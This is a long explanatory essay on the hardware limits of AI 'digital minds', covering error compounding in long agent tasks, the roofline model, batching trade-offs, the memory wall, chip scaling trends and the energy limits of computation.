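Language models have no daily cycle of tiredness, but their performance can decline during a long task. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that the average accuracy of AI agents' steps fell from 58% in the first third of a long run to 44% in the last third. The chips work as well at the end as at the beginning, so the likely cause is the growing context, which includes the model's own earlier mistakes. Starting again with an empty context would remove these mistakes, but also everything useful the agent had learned.

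### Mistakes on faultless chips

A model can make mistakes even on perfect hardware, because of what it has learned and the random choice of tokens. Defences against hardware errors don't catch these mistakes. Replaying a computation with the same inputs exposes a chip's miscalculation because the answer changes, but if the model reasoned badly, the replay gives the same bad answer. Restoring a backup also restores anything the model has learned wrongly.

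Small error rates matter greatly in long tasks. If a task requires *N* correct steps, and each is independently correct with probability *p*, the chance of success is *p*^*N*. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calculates that at 99% accuracy per step, this chance falls below one half at 69 steps. At 99.9%, it takes 693 steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) concludes that improving accuracy from 99% to 99.5% doubles the length of task that a model can finish half the time, even though the gain looks trivial on a test of single questions.

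The same formula implies that high reliability is hard to reach. An agent that completes ten-hour tasks half the time, with a constant risk of failure throughout, would be 99% reliable only on tasks shorter than nine minutes.

Real agents can do better or worse than the formula predicts, because they can correct a mistake or make further mistakes because of it. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested ten models on tasks of different lengths. Their average success rate fell from 76% on short tasks to 51% on tasks about four times as long, whereas the formula predicts about 34%. But one of the models, Qwen3 30B, scored 22% on the longer tasks, below the 33% that the formula predicts from its score on short ones.

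Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, analysed 2,518 runs by various AI agents to measure how one mistake leads to another. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run. After a correct step, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time in software engineering and 5.3% in computer use. After a wrong step, these figures rose to 40.4% and 58.1%. Only 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake succeeded.

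Feedback accounted for much of the difference in agents' success rates. Agents fixing software overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time, because failing tests and error messages alerted them. Agents operating a computer usually noticed that something was wrong but solved the task only 19% of the time. Like a faulty chip's errors, these mistakes can also leave no visible sign, and in 84% of the failed runs in these two fields, the last step looked correct.

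Checking also helps with mistakes in reasoning, but a good checker is harder to build than a checksum. The best of six leading models identified the first mistake in fewer than a third of the runs. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model specifically for this job, and using it to choose among several attempts raised success on one set of computer tasks from 81.8% to 90.2%.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) comes closer to von Neumann's approach. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs from one peg to another, which takes 1,048,575 moves with 20 discs. The system asked the model for one move at a time and chose each move by a vote among repeated answers, so an occasional error never reached the next step. This worked because the model only had to follow a known method. In most jobs, the agent has to work out the method itself, and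 in the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, the first mistake was most often in reasoning or planning.

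## How the five factors limit one another

Improving one hardware factor speeds up a mind only until another factor becomes the bottleneck. While the example system writes a token, its arithmetic units are idle nearly all the time, so faster units would barely speed up the writing. When it reads a long document, the units are busy, and faster ones would help.

### The roofline model

Engineers often look for the bottleneck with the roofline model, which Samuel Williams, Andrew Waterman and David Patterson published in 2009. It compares a chip's peak arithmetic rate with the rate at which its memory can supply data:

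operations per second = the smaller of (peak arithmetic rate) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte read)

On a graph, the formula gives a line that slopes upwards and then turns flat. Tasks that do little arithmetic on each byte lie under the slope, and only more bandwidth speeds them up. Once a task does enough arithmetic per byte to lie under the flat part, only faster arithmetic helps.

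A Blackwell accelerator peaks at about 4.5 × 10^15 operations a second on 8-bit numbers, well above the deliberately low figure of 10^15 used earlier. With 8 TB/s of bandwidth, its line turns flat at about 560 operations per byte. (The example's 192 GB of memory per chip is slightly generous, since Nvidia's *数据中心深度学习的推理性能*, a page of benchmark results, lists the B200 with 180 GB.)

Writing one token for one user takes a multiplication and an addition for each one-byte parameter, or 2 operations per byte, so the chip works at about 0.4% of its peak rate. A forum post, *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference*, describes the same problem on older hardware, using the example of a model with 1.6 trillion parameters on 20 H100s. Each token takes 0.05 milliseconds of arithmetic and 27 milliseconds of reading from memory, so the chips run at about 0.2% of their peak.

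When a model reads a prompt, each parameter serves many tokens, so arithmetic can become the limit. For the example system, this happens at about 5,600 tokens. A prompt of 10,000 tokens takes 10^15 operations, and the system reads at most its full 1,000 GB of parameters, so it performs at least 1,000 operations per byte, which is enough to make arithmetic the limit. If the model used all of its parameters for every token, the threshold would be about 280 tokens. Dividing a model into experts reduces the arithmetic but makes the arithmetic units harder to keep busy.

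Nvidia's H200 has the same arithmetic circuits as the H100 but more and faster memory, so comparing the two isolates the effect of memory. The H200 produces up to 1.9 times as many tokens with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, according to *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, by the venture capital firm Wing. Its memory bandwidth is only about 1.4 times that of the H100, so the rest of the gain probably comes from the larger memory, which lets the chip serve more users at once.

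Amazon's Trainium3 chip is a second test. It has about 17% of the 4-bit arithmetic of Nvidia's GB300 and 60% of the memory bandwidth, and it costs about 30% as much to own and run. If arithmetic were the limit, each token would cost nearly 1.8 times as much on Trainium3 as on the GB300. If bandwidth were the limit, each token would cost half as much. The Russian news report *Собственный ИИ-ускоритель Amazon Trainium3 обошёл Nvidia по экономике генерации токенов* (2026) gives SemiAnalysis's estimates of the profit margin on one model's tokens, sold at the same price, as 73.5% on Trainium3 and 53% on the GB300. The implied costs are 26.5% and 47% of the price, a ratio of 0.56, which is close to the bandwidth prediction. These are one firm's estimates for a single model, and Trainium3 sometimes did worse at reading prompts, where arithmetic matters more.

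When a chip's measured speed falls short of the roofline, the software usually needs improvement, according to Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking*. But the basic roofline model covers only one chip and its memory. *Efficient LLM Inference* (2025) adds limits from memory capacity and from the time chips spend waiting for one another.

### Ten times better, one factor at a time

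The table shows the effect of improving one part of the example system tenfold and leaving the rest alone. Before any improvement, each token takes about 3 microseconds of arithmetic, 0.8 milliseconds of reading parameters and 0.9 milliseconds of exchanges between chips (the middle of the 0.6 to 1.2 range given earlier). When processing the prompt, the chips do arithmetic while they read parameters, but they stop for each exchange.

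| Tenfold improvement | Tokens a second for one user | Time to read a 10,000-token prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 590 | 75 milliseconds |
| Faster arithmetic | 590 | 63 milliseconds |
| More memory bandwidth | 1,020 | 75 milliseconds |
| Shorter delay per exchange | 1,140 | 75 milliseconds |
| More bandwidth between chips | 590 | 33 milliseconds |
| More memory | 590 | 75 milliseconds |
| Fewer hardware failures | 590 | 75 milliseconds |
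| More memory bandwidth and shorter delay | 5,900 | 75 milliseconds |

Increasing arithmetic capacity tenfold speeds up a single line of thought by less than 0.2%. Improvements that help with writing do almost nothing for reading, and vice versa. Improving both memory bandwidth and delay makes writing ten times as fast, but improving only one of them less than doubles the speed, because the time taken by the other stays the same.

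The starting speed of 590 tokens a second is realistic. In SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, a server with eight B200s generated up to 500 tokens a second per user with GLM-5, a model with 744 billion parameters at 8 bits each. Engineers reached that speed by compiling all the steps for a token into one program, so that each chip could do arithmetic, read memory and communicate at the same time. The two figures are close partly by luck, since the models differ and software can change such speeds a great deal.

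Adding chips is a less effective way to get more bandwidth. With 80 chips instead of eight, each would read a tenth as much data, and the speed would rise to 1,020 tokens a second if the exchanges took no longer. But exchanges among 80 chips normally take longer. If they took twice as long, the speed would be about 530 tokens a second, slower than with eight chips. Without faster exchanges, even an unlimited number of chips could not exceed about 1,100 tokens a second.

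Ten times the memory would leave 27 times as much room for key-value caches, because the parameters would take up no more space. Fewer failures would hardly affect a single server, because at the failure rate of Meta's Llama 3 run, its eight GPUs would have an interruption only about once in nine months. For a training run on 100,000 GPUs, the same reduction in failures would be worth far more than faster arithmetic in each chip.

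### A few fast minds or many slow ones

Batching, or serving many users at once, uses arithmetic units that would otherwise be idle. The system generates the next token for every user in one pass through the model, which raises total output. But each pass takes longer, so each user gets tokens more slowly.

Suppose each conversation on the example system has a 2 GB cache, which holds about 28,000 tokens with compression like DeepSeek V3's. Suppose also that 32 users together need 55% of the experts, as in the profile of DeepSeek R1.

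| Users at once | Data read per pass | Time per pass | Tokens a second for each user | Total tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 GB | 1.7 milliseconds | 580 | 580 |
| 32 | 614 GB | 11 milliseconds | 93 | 3,000 |
| 256 | 1,512 GB | 26 milliseconds | 38 | 9,700 |

The same hardware can run one mind at more than 100 times human reading speed, or 256 minds at about eight times human reading speed each. Most of the gain in total throughput comes once the system is already reading all of its experts, because each additional mind then adds only its own cache to the data that must be read.

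Even with 256 users, the arithmetic units are busy less than 3% of the time, and the caches nearly fill the memory. Keeping the units fully busy would take thousands of users and many more chips to hold their caches. Caches also limit the benefit of batching because, unlike the parameters, each cache serves only one conversation. At 2 GB of cache per conversation, the system could write at most 32,000 tokens a second in total, even if reading the parameters took no time.

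Real servers have a wider range between the setting that is fastest for one user and the setting that produces the most tokens in total. A server with eight B200s produced 58,582 tokens a second in total with DeepSeek R1, according to Nvidia. That is more than 100 times the 500 tokens a second that one user could get from GLM-5, a model of similar size, on the same kind of server. Short conversations and 4-bit numbers make it possible to process the large batches needed for the higher total.

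Linking chips into a rack helps most at intermediate speeds. Nine separate servers of eight chips must each store and read their own copy of the model, while a rack of 72 linked chips needs only one copy, so a single read can serve nine times as many users. Patel and colleagues found that, at 60 tokens a second per user, each chip in such a rack produced nearly three times as many tokens as a similar chip in an ordinary server. At 130 tokens a second, the advantage had almost vanished, because so few users can share a machine at that speed that eight chips can handle their work. The rack's tokens also cost more than the server's at that speed.

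*Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) calculates the whole trade-off between speed and cost for several models, using the best batch size and division of work at each point. Operators can improve the trade-off by processing prompts on one group of chips and generating tokens on another, because each new prompt interrupts generation when the same chips do both. Many operators do this, sending the finished cache from the first group to the second. On Nvidia's hardware, Patel and colleagues found that this arrangement produced more tokens per chip at almost every speed. On AMD's MI355X, it helped only with large batches and slow output, probably because the software was less well tuned.

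Batching also favours large operators, because a company with thousands of customers can use each read of the parameters to serve many of them at once. A company with only one customer has to read the parameters for that customer alone.

A digital mind has to wait for its memory, but batching lets one copy of its knowledge serve hundreds of minds at once. A brain avoids this wait because its synapses have no separate memory. However, it can't batch, since a second train of thought in another body can't use the knowledge stored in those synapses.

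### Counting the agents a chip can serve

A chip's peak arithmetic rate is a poor guide to how many AI agents it can run, because arithmetic is often not the bottleneck. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which also accounts for memory and communication between chips.

The index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once in typical agent work. Each request has 262,000 tokens of earlier text in the cache and about 1,000 new ones, according to a Russian account of the results, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*. By this measure, one GB300 can serve as many requests at once as eight H200s, although its peak rate for 8-bit arithmetic is only about two and a half times as high as one H200's.

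Memory probably explains much of the difference. The example system's model would fill 1,000 GB of the 1,128 GB on a server of eight H200s, leaving room for about seven caches of 262,000 tokens at DeepSeek V3's level of compression. Eight GB300s have 2,304 GB, enough for the model and about 71 such caches. Doubling the memory makes room for ten times as many conversations because the model takes up a fixed amount. The GB300 can also do arithmetic on 4-bit numbers, which the H200 can't.

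Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the total capacity of all AI chips sold to date grew 4.6-fold for agent work between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, but only 2.6-fold for 8-bit arithmetic. The 90% range for the agent figure is 4.2 to 5.1, reflecting uncertainty about which chips were sold. Nvidia's Blackwell chips made up 73% of the capacity for agents but only half of the peak arithmetic.

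The index estimates what the hardware could do with good software. When Epoch AI checked it against Kimi K3, the GB300's real throughput was about half the estimate. The growth figure would not change if every chip fell short by half, but new chips often have less mature software than old ones. Patel and colleagues found that the H200 ran one DeepSeek workload close to its theoretical peak, so the real growth in capacity may have been less than 4.6 times.

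The GB300 has an even larger lead in one direct test than on the index. AA-AgentPerf, a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, replays recorded sessions of coding agents and counts how many agents a system can serve at a required speed. The slowest tier requires 20 tokens a second and a first token within ten seconds in 95% of cases, according to Forkast, and the fastest requires 180 tokens a second. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* lists 57.5 agents for each GB300 and 1.4 for each H200, a ratio of 41. Nvidia, which publicised the result, prefers to compare agents per megawatt, and on that measure the GB300 serves about 20 times as many.

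The test used DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose 1.6 trillion parameters would not fit in the memory of eight H200s at 8 bits each and would take up most of it even at 4 bits. The lead would probably be much smaller with a smaller model, so no single ratio describes how much better one chip is than another.

### Which factors can replace others

Storage can replace computation, as when people memorize multiplication tables instead of adding repeatedly. Processing all 263,000 tokens of one of Epoch AI's requests would take about 260 times as much arithmetic as processing it with the first 262,000 already cached. The cache takes up about 18 GB of memory for each conversation. Coding agents depend heavily on caching because each step adds a little text to a long record. SemiAnalysis reports that the cache supplies most of each request in its tests.

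Lower precision can substitute for extra bandwidth and memory. At 4 bits per parameter, the example system would have half as much to read and would write about 770 tokens a second instead of 590. It would also have almost twice as much memory free for caches. Sometimes a model can run on a machine only at lower precision. Wing estimates that Llama 3.1 405B needs about 1,053 GB at 16 bits per parameter, more than the 640 GB in a server of eight H100s. At 8 bits, the parameters take up only 405 GB.

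Fast memory is much harder to replace with slow storage. The example system could keep its parameters on a solid-state drive, but at 10 GB a second it would take five seconds to read the 50 GB needed for each token. Designers can also give up capacity to get more bandwidth. *RPU* (2026) proposes a chip whose memory holds less than usual but uses less energy and costs less, which lets a system have more bandwidth.

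Giving each server its own copy of a model can remove the need for servers to communicate while they generate text, but the copies use more memory and each server repeats the same reading. Redundancy can make up for unreliable parts, though it takes up 5–20% of a large training cluster's time in the better systems. Speculative decoding can use spare arithmetic capacity to avoid some memory reads, as long as its guesses are good.

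A few fast elements can do the work of many slow ones. Many slow elements can replace a fast one only if the work divides into parts that can run at the same time, because adding elements doesn't shorten a series of steps that must run in order.

Training can be split efficiently across many chips. In a November 2026 benchmark based on DeepSeek-V3, Nvidia cut the time to reach a set quality from about 16 minutes with 256 of its Vera Rubin chips to about 4 minutes with 1,024. Trading Center's *Nvidia Vera Rubin, da 16 a circa 4 minuti su DeepSeek* reports Nvidia's figure of 97% for the scaling efficiency, which means four times as many chips made training about 3.9 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, only about 1% of the training time on 256 chips was spent on work that the extra chips couldn't speed up.

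Dividing the work of writing a long answer among more chips speeds it up only modestly. The example system takes about 17 seconds to write 10,000 tokens for one user. Four times as many chips would reduce this to 11 seconds at best, a speedup of only 1.5, because the chips would spend at least as long exchanging data as before.

This difference affects how an owner should use a large machine. A laboratory with 1,024 chips and four training experiments could run all four at once for 16 minutes, or one after another for 4 minutes each. Both plans finish at about the same time, but the second gives a result after 4 minutes that the later experiments can use. When the machine is generating written answers, putting all the chips on one text at a time would waste most of them, and the owner has to decide how much output to give up for a faster reply.

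## How fast each factor has improved, and how far it can go

Bostrom's argument depended on how fast hardware was improving and how much further it could go. The factors have improved at very different rates. An Nvidia accelerator from 2025 does thousands of times as much arithmetic as one from 2007, but its clock runs only about 40% faster.

### Moore's law and Dennard scaling

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components manufacturers could economically fit on a chip had been doubling every year. In 1975 he changed the forecast to a doubling every two years. Moore's law is an observation about transistor counts, and it doesn't by itself imply that chips get faster. It has held up well. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971 and Nvidia's Blackwell had 208 billion in 2024, which is a doubling every two years for 53 years. (Blackwell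 joins two pieces of silicon, which helps it a little.)

Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM explained in 1974 why smaller transistors could also be faster. If engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor to 0.7 times its old size and lower the voltage by the same factor, the transistor takes up half the area and switches in 0.7 times the time. The clock can then run 1.4 times as fast. Each switch takes about a third as much energy, because that energy is proportional to the transistor's capacitance, which falls to 0.7 times its old value, and to the square of the voltage, which falls to 0.49 times. Even with 1.4 times as many switches a second, each transistor uses about half as much power, so a chip of the same size can hold twice as many transistors without giving off more heat.

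While this lasted, clock rates rose about 30% a year, from 0.74 million cycles a second in Intel's first microprocessor to 3.8 billion in its Pentium 4 in 2004.

Dennard scaling ended because engineers could not keep lowering the voltage. A transistor turns on when its control voltage passes a threshold, and a lower supply voltage needs a lower threshold. But each 60 to 100 millivolt reduction in the threshold increases the current leaking through a switched-off transistor about tenfold. By the mid-2000s this leakage was a large part of a chip's power use, and supply voltages stopped falling at around one volt. With voltage no longer falling, raising the clock speed made chips hotter. Intel cancelled a planned 4 GHz Pentium 4 in 2004, and twenty years later its fastest desktop processor reached 6.2 GHz in short bursts, an increase of only about 2.5% a year.

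As transistors shrank, more fit on a chip, and designers used the extra ones to do more calculations at once. Nvidia's Tesla C870, from 2007, had 128 arithmetic cores running at 1.35 GHz. The B300, from 2025, runs at about 1.9 GHz and does about 6,500 times as much arithmetic per second. The faster clock accounts for a factor of 1.4, and the rest comes from having more arithmetic units and using 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones.

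Even the growth in transistor counts is getting harder to sustain. Hennessy (2026) notes in *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI* that the time between generations of manufacturing technology is increasing. The semiconductor industry planned these generations together for 25 years, but gave up its shared roadmap about ten years ago because planning had become too difficult.

### Growth rates since the clock stalled

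Most of the table's figures for chips come from *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* by Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026). They collected the specifications of 102 GPUs released between 2007 and 2025 and fitted a constant yearly growth rate to each specification. The figure for performance per dollar comes from Epoch AI and is based on estimates of chip sales and prices. The figure for memory delay comes from Kevin Chang's 2017 thesis on computer memory, which found that ordinary memory chips had become only about 1.3 times quicker to respond since 1999.

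| Quantity | Change per year | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock rate of desktop processors | +30%, then +2.5% | 1971–2004, then 2004–2024 | Intel's specifications |
| 16-bit arithmetic per chip | +62% | 2007–2025 | Del Sozzo and colleagues |
| Performance per dollar | +49% | 2023–2025 | Epoch AI |
| Arithmetic per watt, best chip of each year | +55% | 2007–2025 | Del Sozzo and colleagues |
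| Memory capacity per chip | +23% | 2007–2025 | Del Sozzo and colleagues |
| Memory bandwidth per chip | +23% | 2007–2025 | Del Sozzo and colleagues |
| Memory response time | 1–2% quicker | 1999–2017 | Chang |
| Bandwidth of links inside a server, per chip | +35% | 2016–2024 | Nvidia's specifications |
| Interruptions per GPU | no clear trend | since 2024 | Meta's training runs |
| Interruptions per cluster | from one every 3 hours (16,384 GPUs) to one every 18 minutes (100,000 GPUs) | since 2024 | Meta's training runs |

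The reliability figures come from only a few training runs. Meta's job on 32,000 GPUs had fewer interruptions per GPU than its Llama 3 run, but the rate was about 70% higher on the cluster of 100,000. That cluster failed more often mainly because of its size.

The 62% for arithmetic depends on what one counts. It is the growth in the peak rate on Nvidia's specification sheets, including the special circuits for multiplying matrices that Nvidia added in 2017. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, studies that cover more kinds of chip, or treat those circuits separately, find growth 26 to 37 percentage points lower. "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive, gives almost twice their rate because it also counts the move from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers.

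Nvidia has also made its newest chips faster at the arithmetic AI uses by removing most of their 64-bit circuits. Scientific simulations often need 64-bit numbers, but AI doesn't. AMD's best chip of 2025 does 64-bit arithmetic about 63 times as fast as Nvidia's B300. A brain emulation that needed 64-bit precision would have gained far less from recent hardware than language models have.

For work that can run in parallel, the new approach has nearly restored the old pace. The 16-bit arithmetic performance of each year's best Nvidia chip grew by 69% a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues put this only slightly below the growth in desktop processor performance in the late 1990s, when Dennard scaling was at its height. This time, however, the best chip's launch price also rose by 23% a year, and its power use rose from 171 to 1,100 watts.

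### Better chips and more of them

The world's total computing power has grown much faster than that of individual chips, because companies have bought many more chips. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. If each dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing power every year, spending must have grown about 1.7-fold a year to produce the 2.5-fold growth.

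Over a longer period, spending matters even more. By Epoch AI's figures, quarterly spending on AI chips rose 16-fold in constant dollars, from about $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to about $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Each dollar also bought 2.5 times as much computing power, so the total computing power sold per quarter rose about 40-fold.

Counts of chips show the same split. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that shipments of Google's TPUs rose by 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, while their combined computing power doubled. The average chip was therefore about 20% more powerful, and most of the growth came from shipping more chips.

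Performance per dollar has also improved unevenly. It rose only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, while companies were mostly buying H100s, and then roughly doubled each year as Blackwell chips took over. A trend fitted to three years of such jumps is imprecise, so Epoch AI's range is wide, at 36% to 66% a year.

Prices also reflect profit margins. In late 2025, a dollar bought 2.5 times as much peak performance in Google's TPU v6e as in Nvidia's GB300, but the TPU's price is what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while the GB300's includes Nvidia's large margin. Stronger competition could therefore make computing cheaper even if the chips did not improve.

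### The memory wall

If arithmetic speed grows by 62% a year and memory bandwidth by 23%, a chip can do about 32% more arithmetic each year for every byte it can read. Engineers call the resulting bottleneck the memory wall, a term William Wulf and Sally McKee introduced in 1995. The C870 of 2007 could do about 4.5 operations in the time it took to read one byte. A Blackwell chip can do about 280 with 16-bit numbers, so a program has to do about 60 times as many operations on each byte it reads to keep the arithmetic units busy.

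Arithmetic circuits benefit directly from smaller transistors. Main memory gains less, because each bit is stored as charge in a capacitor, and a capacitor that shrinks too far can't hold enough charge to be read reliably. The data must also travel from the memory chips to the processor, and only a limited number of wires fit along a chip's edge.

The main response has been high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks memory chips and places the stack right beside the processor, connected by thousands of short wires. Nvidia first used HBM in 2016, in chips that had more than twice the bandwidth of the best earlier chip, though at first only half the capacity. Among GPUs that use HBM, bandwidth per chip has grown by 27% a year, still well below the growth in arithmetic speed.

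HBM does little to reduce memory delay. A GPU usually switches to other work while it waits for data. As Hennessy points out, this hides the delay but can't make up for a lack of bandwidth. It also requires other work to be available, and a single digital mind may have none if it must finish each thought before starting the next.

For 16-bit numbers, the gap between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth has not grown since 2022. The H100 can do about 295 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory, slightly more than the later Blackwell. But the gap is growing again for the 4-bit numbers that designers now favour. Nvidia says its newest chip, Rubin, has five times Blackwell's 4-bit arithmetic speed and 2.8 times its memory bandwidth.

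Companies have also added a great deal of bandwidth by buying more chips. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the total memory bandwidth of AI chips shipped since 2022 grew 4.1-fold a year, reaching 70 million TB a second by the end of 2025. Epoch AI also estimates that total computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The two periods may not match exactly, but bandwidth has apparently grown at least as fast as computing power across the industry.

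That much bandwidth would supply about 1.1 million copies of the example system. If each copy served 256 conversations at once, as in the batching example, they would run 280 million conversations, each at about eight times human reading speed. The real number is lower because companies also use these chips for training, and some chips are old or not yet installed.

Memory's share of the component cost of AI chips rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, according to Epoch AI, while the share for the silicon that does the arithmetic stayed at 13–14%. Total spending on components rose by about $30 billion between 2024 and 2025, and memory accounted for $20 billion of that increase.

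Memory also limited how many AI chips the industry could make. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's supply of HBM and of the advanced packaging that joins it to the processor, but only about 12% of the most advanced logic chips. More logic factories would therefore not have raised AI chip output much.

Demand for HBM then exceeded supply, and Epoch AI reports that HBM prices spiked in early 2026. The shortage spread to ordinary computers because every factory line that switched to HBM reduced the supply of standard memory. HBM takes about three times as much silicon per bit as standard memory, according to the manufacturer Micron. In January 2026 the market research firm TrendForce forecast that contract prices for standard memory would rise by 55–60% in one quarter.

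### More minds, or faster ones?

For digital minds, these trends have favoured larger models and more copies over faster thinking. After ten years at the rates in the table, a chip could do about 125 times as much arithmetic per second but would have only eight times as much memory bandwidth. A language model of fixed size on a fixed number of chips could then write for one user at most eight times as fast, and only if the delays when chips exchange results shrank just as quickly. Its owner could also buy many more chips to run larger models or more copies.

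The recent rise in token speeds seems to contradict this, since a trillion-parameter model runs at 981 tokens a second on Cerebras's wafers and at around 50 on many ordinary services. But most of that increase came from a single change of design, which was to keep the parameters on the same silicon as the arithmetic units. Cerebras's successive wafers show how little this design has gained since:

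| Wafer | Transistors | Memory on the wafer | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (2019) | 1.2 trillion | 18 GB | 9,000 TB/s |
| Second (2021) | 2.6 trillion | 40 GB | 20,000 TB/s |
| Third (2024) | 4 trillion | 44 GB | 21,000 TB/s |

Between the second and third wafers, the number of transistors grew by more than half, but memory grew by only 10% and bandwidth by 5%. On-chip memory cells have nearly stopped shrinking. The cell in one version of the chipmaker TSMC's 3-nanometre process is the same size as in its 5-nanometre process. A trillion parameters at 8 bits each would fill the memory of 23 of these wafers, so the speed requires giving up a lot of capacity.

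The other recent gains in speed came from smaller batches, fewer active parameters and speculative decoding. These also use plentiful hardware to increase speed, and owners may find more such methods. But none of them is a steady improvement in the hardware itself, as rising clock rates were.

### Are the gains nearly over?

Tim Dettmers, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI known for methods that run models on low-precision numbers, argued in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025) that GPUs will no longer improve in any way that matters. He points out that a chip's large caches are slower than its small ones, though both use the same kind of memory, because data in the large ones has to travel further. As transistors shrink, arithmetic takes fewer resources and moving data takes a larger share of them. He says a designer could easily build a chip capable of 10^19 operations a second,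 but no memory could supply it with data fast enough.

In his view, performance per dollar peaked around 2018, and every improvement since has been a feature that helps only once: 16-bit numbers, matrix circuits, HBM, faster copying of data within the chip, then 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. He expects better HBM and cheaper packaging, but little else. He expects improvements to whole racks of chips to run out in 2026 or 2027. Each equal step in a model's ability takes a multiple of the previous computing power, and until now cheaper chips have offset much of that cost. Without cheaper chips, the cost grows exponentially, and he gives scaling "maybe one, maybe two more years".

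Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level GPU software at the cloud company Together AI, replied a week later that existing chips do much less than they could (Together AI, *Research POV*, 2025). He argues that leading training runs such as DeepSeek-V3 use about 20% of the chips' peak arithmetic speed, and that systems that answer users often use less than 10%. He adds that the models of 2025 were trained on older hardware, and that clusters of more than 100,000 of the latest chips had yet to show their effect.

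The date in Dettmers's argument is wrong. By Epoch AI's estimate, the GB300 gives 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100 of 2016. Part of that gain came from the introduction of matrix circuits in 2017, so a comparison with the A100 of 2020 is a harder test. In late 2025, a dollar bought 3.6 times as much performance in a GB300 as it had in an A100 in 2023. Epoch AI multiplies operations by the number of bits in each, so halving the precision to double the speed doesn't count as a gain. About a third of the GB300's score seems to come from its unusually fast 4-bit circuits, but without them it would still give about 2.4 times as much performance per dollar as the A100.

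His forecast is better supported than his account of the past. Number formats went from 16 bits to 4 in two halvings, and only two more are possible before each number is a single bit. Models also store less in lower-precision parameters, so the last halvings will probably help less than the earlier ones did. Rubin's increases in arithmetic speed and bandwidth show that large gains continued into 2026. However, the bandwidth gain came from better HBM, which he had allowed for, and much of the arithmetic gain came from using 4-bit numbers. Rubin's effect on performance per dollar depends on its price.

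Fu's figure of 20% depends on which peak speed one uses. DeepSeek trained V3, which has 37 billion active parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens in about 2.66 million GPU-hours. At six operations per active parameter per token, each chip averaged 3.4 × 10^14 operations a second, which is 17% of its 8-bit peak but 35% of its 16-bit peak. Fu's figure is fair because V3 did most of its arithmetic in 8 bits, but a 16-bit run at the same speed could look twice as efficient.

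Better software can therefore give at most about a fivefold gain in training, and probably much less. A full fivefold gain would equal about four years of improvement in performance per dollar, but only one year of growth in the computing used for leading training runs. When models write text, the memory wall causes most of the low utilisation, so better software can use only part of the idle arithmetic capacity. Fu is right that there is room for improvement, and it could postpone the slowdown that Dettmers predicts, but this gain, too, can be made only once.

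The two discussed their essays in *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), an episode of The MAD Podcast that ended with more varied hardware and small specialised models as things to watch. More varied hardware could matter more to digital minds than another generation of GPUs, since the largest recent gain in thinking speed came from a chip that isn't a GPU.

### Energy and heat

Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing information. In 1961 Rolf Landauer of IBM (not the Landauer who estimated human memory) showed that erasing one bit must release at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, this is

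1.38 × 10^−23 × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10^−21 joules

A B300 uses 1,100 watts and can do about 2.25 × 10^15 16-bit operations a second, so each operation uses about 5 × 10^−13 joules. That is enough to erase 170 million bits at the Landauer bound. If one operation erases a few thousand bits in its internal steps, the chip uses tens of thousands of times the minimum energy.

A practical computer can't get close to the Landauer bound, because heat must not flip its bits at random. In the simplest model, heat flips a bit with a probability of about e^(−*E*/*kT*), where *E* is the energy that holds the bit in place. Reducing this probability to one in 10^24, roughly the rate of undetected faults in the training runs described earlier, requires an *E* of about 55 *kT*, or 80 times the Landauer bound. By this estimate, the energy chips use could still fall by a factor of a few hundred before they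 became unreliable.

A more careful estimate gives a similar result. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, 2023) adds up the energy that conventional chips must use to switch transistors and charge the wires between them, plus the energy lost to leakage. Its central estimate of the maximum efficiency is 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule, about 200 times that of chips at the time. If efficiency kept rising by 55% a year, it would reach that limit around 2035. The estimate combines several uncertain quantities and could easily be wrong by a large factor.

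If Carlsmith's best guess is right, the brain does 10^15 operations a second on 20 watts, about 25 times as many per joule as a Blackwell chip, so a 200-fold gain in energy efficiency would be enough for chips to overtake it. If Bostrom's figure of 10^17 is right, the brain is 2,500 times as efficient as a Blackwell chip, and conventional chips would never catch up.

Cooling a chip lowers the Landauer bound, but the refrigerator uses at least as much energy as the chip saves. Reversible computing avoids the bound by never erasing information. It copies out the result of each calculation, then undoes the calculation. In most proposed designs, the circuits waste less energy the more slowly they run, so they would suit a machine with many slow elements, like a brain, better than one with a few fast elements.

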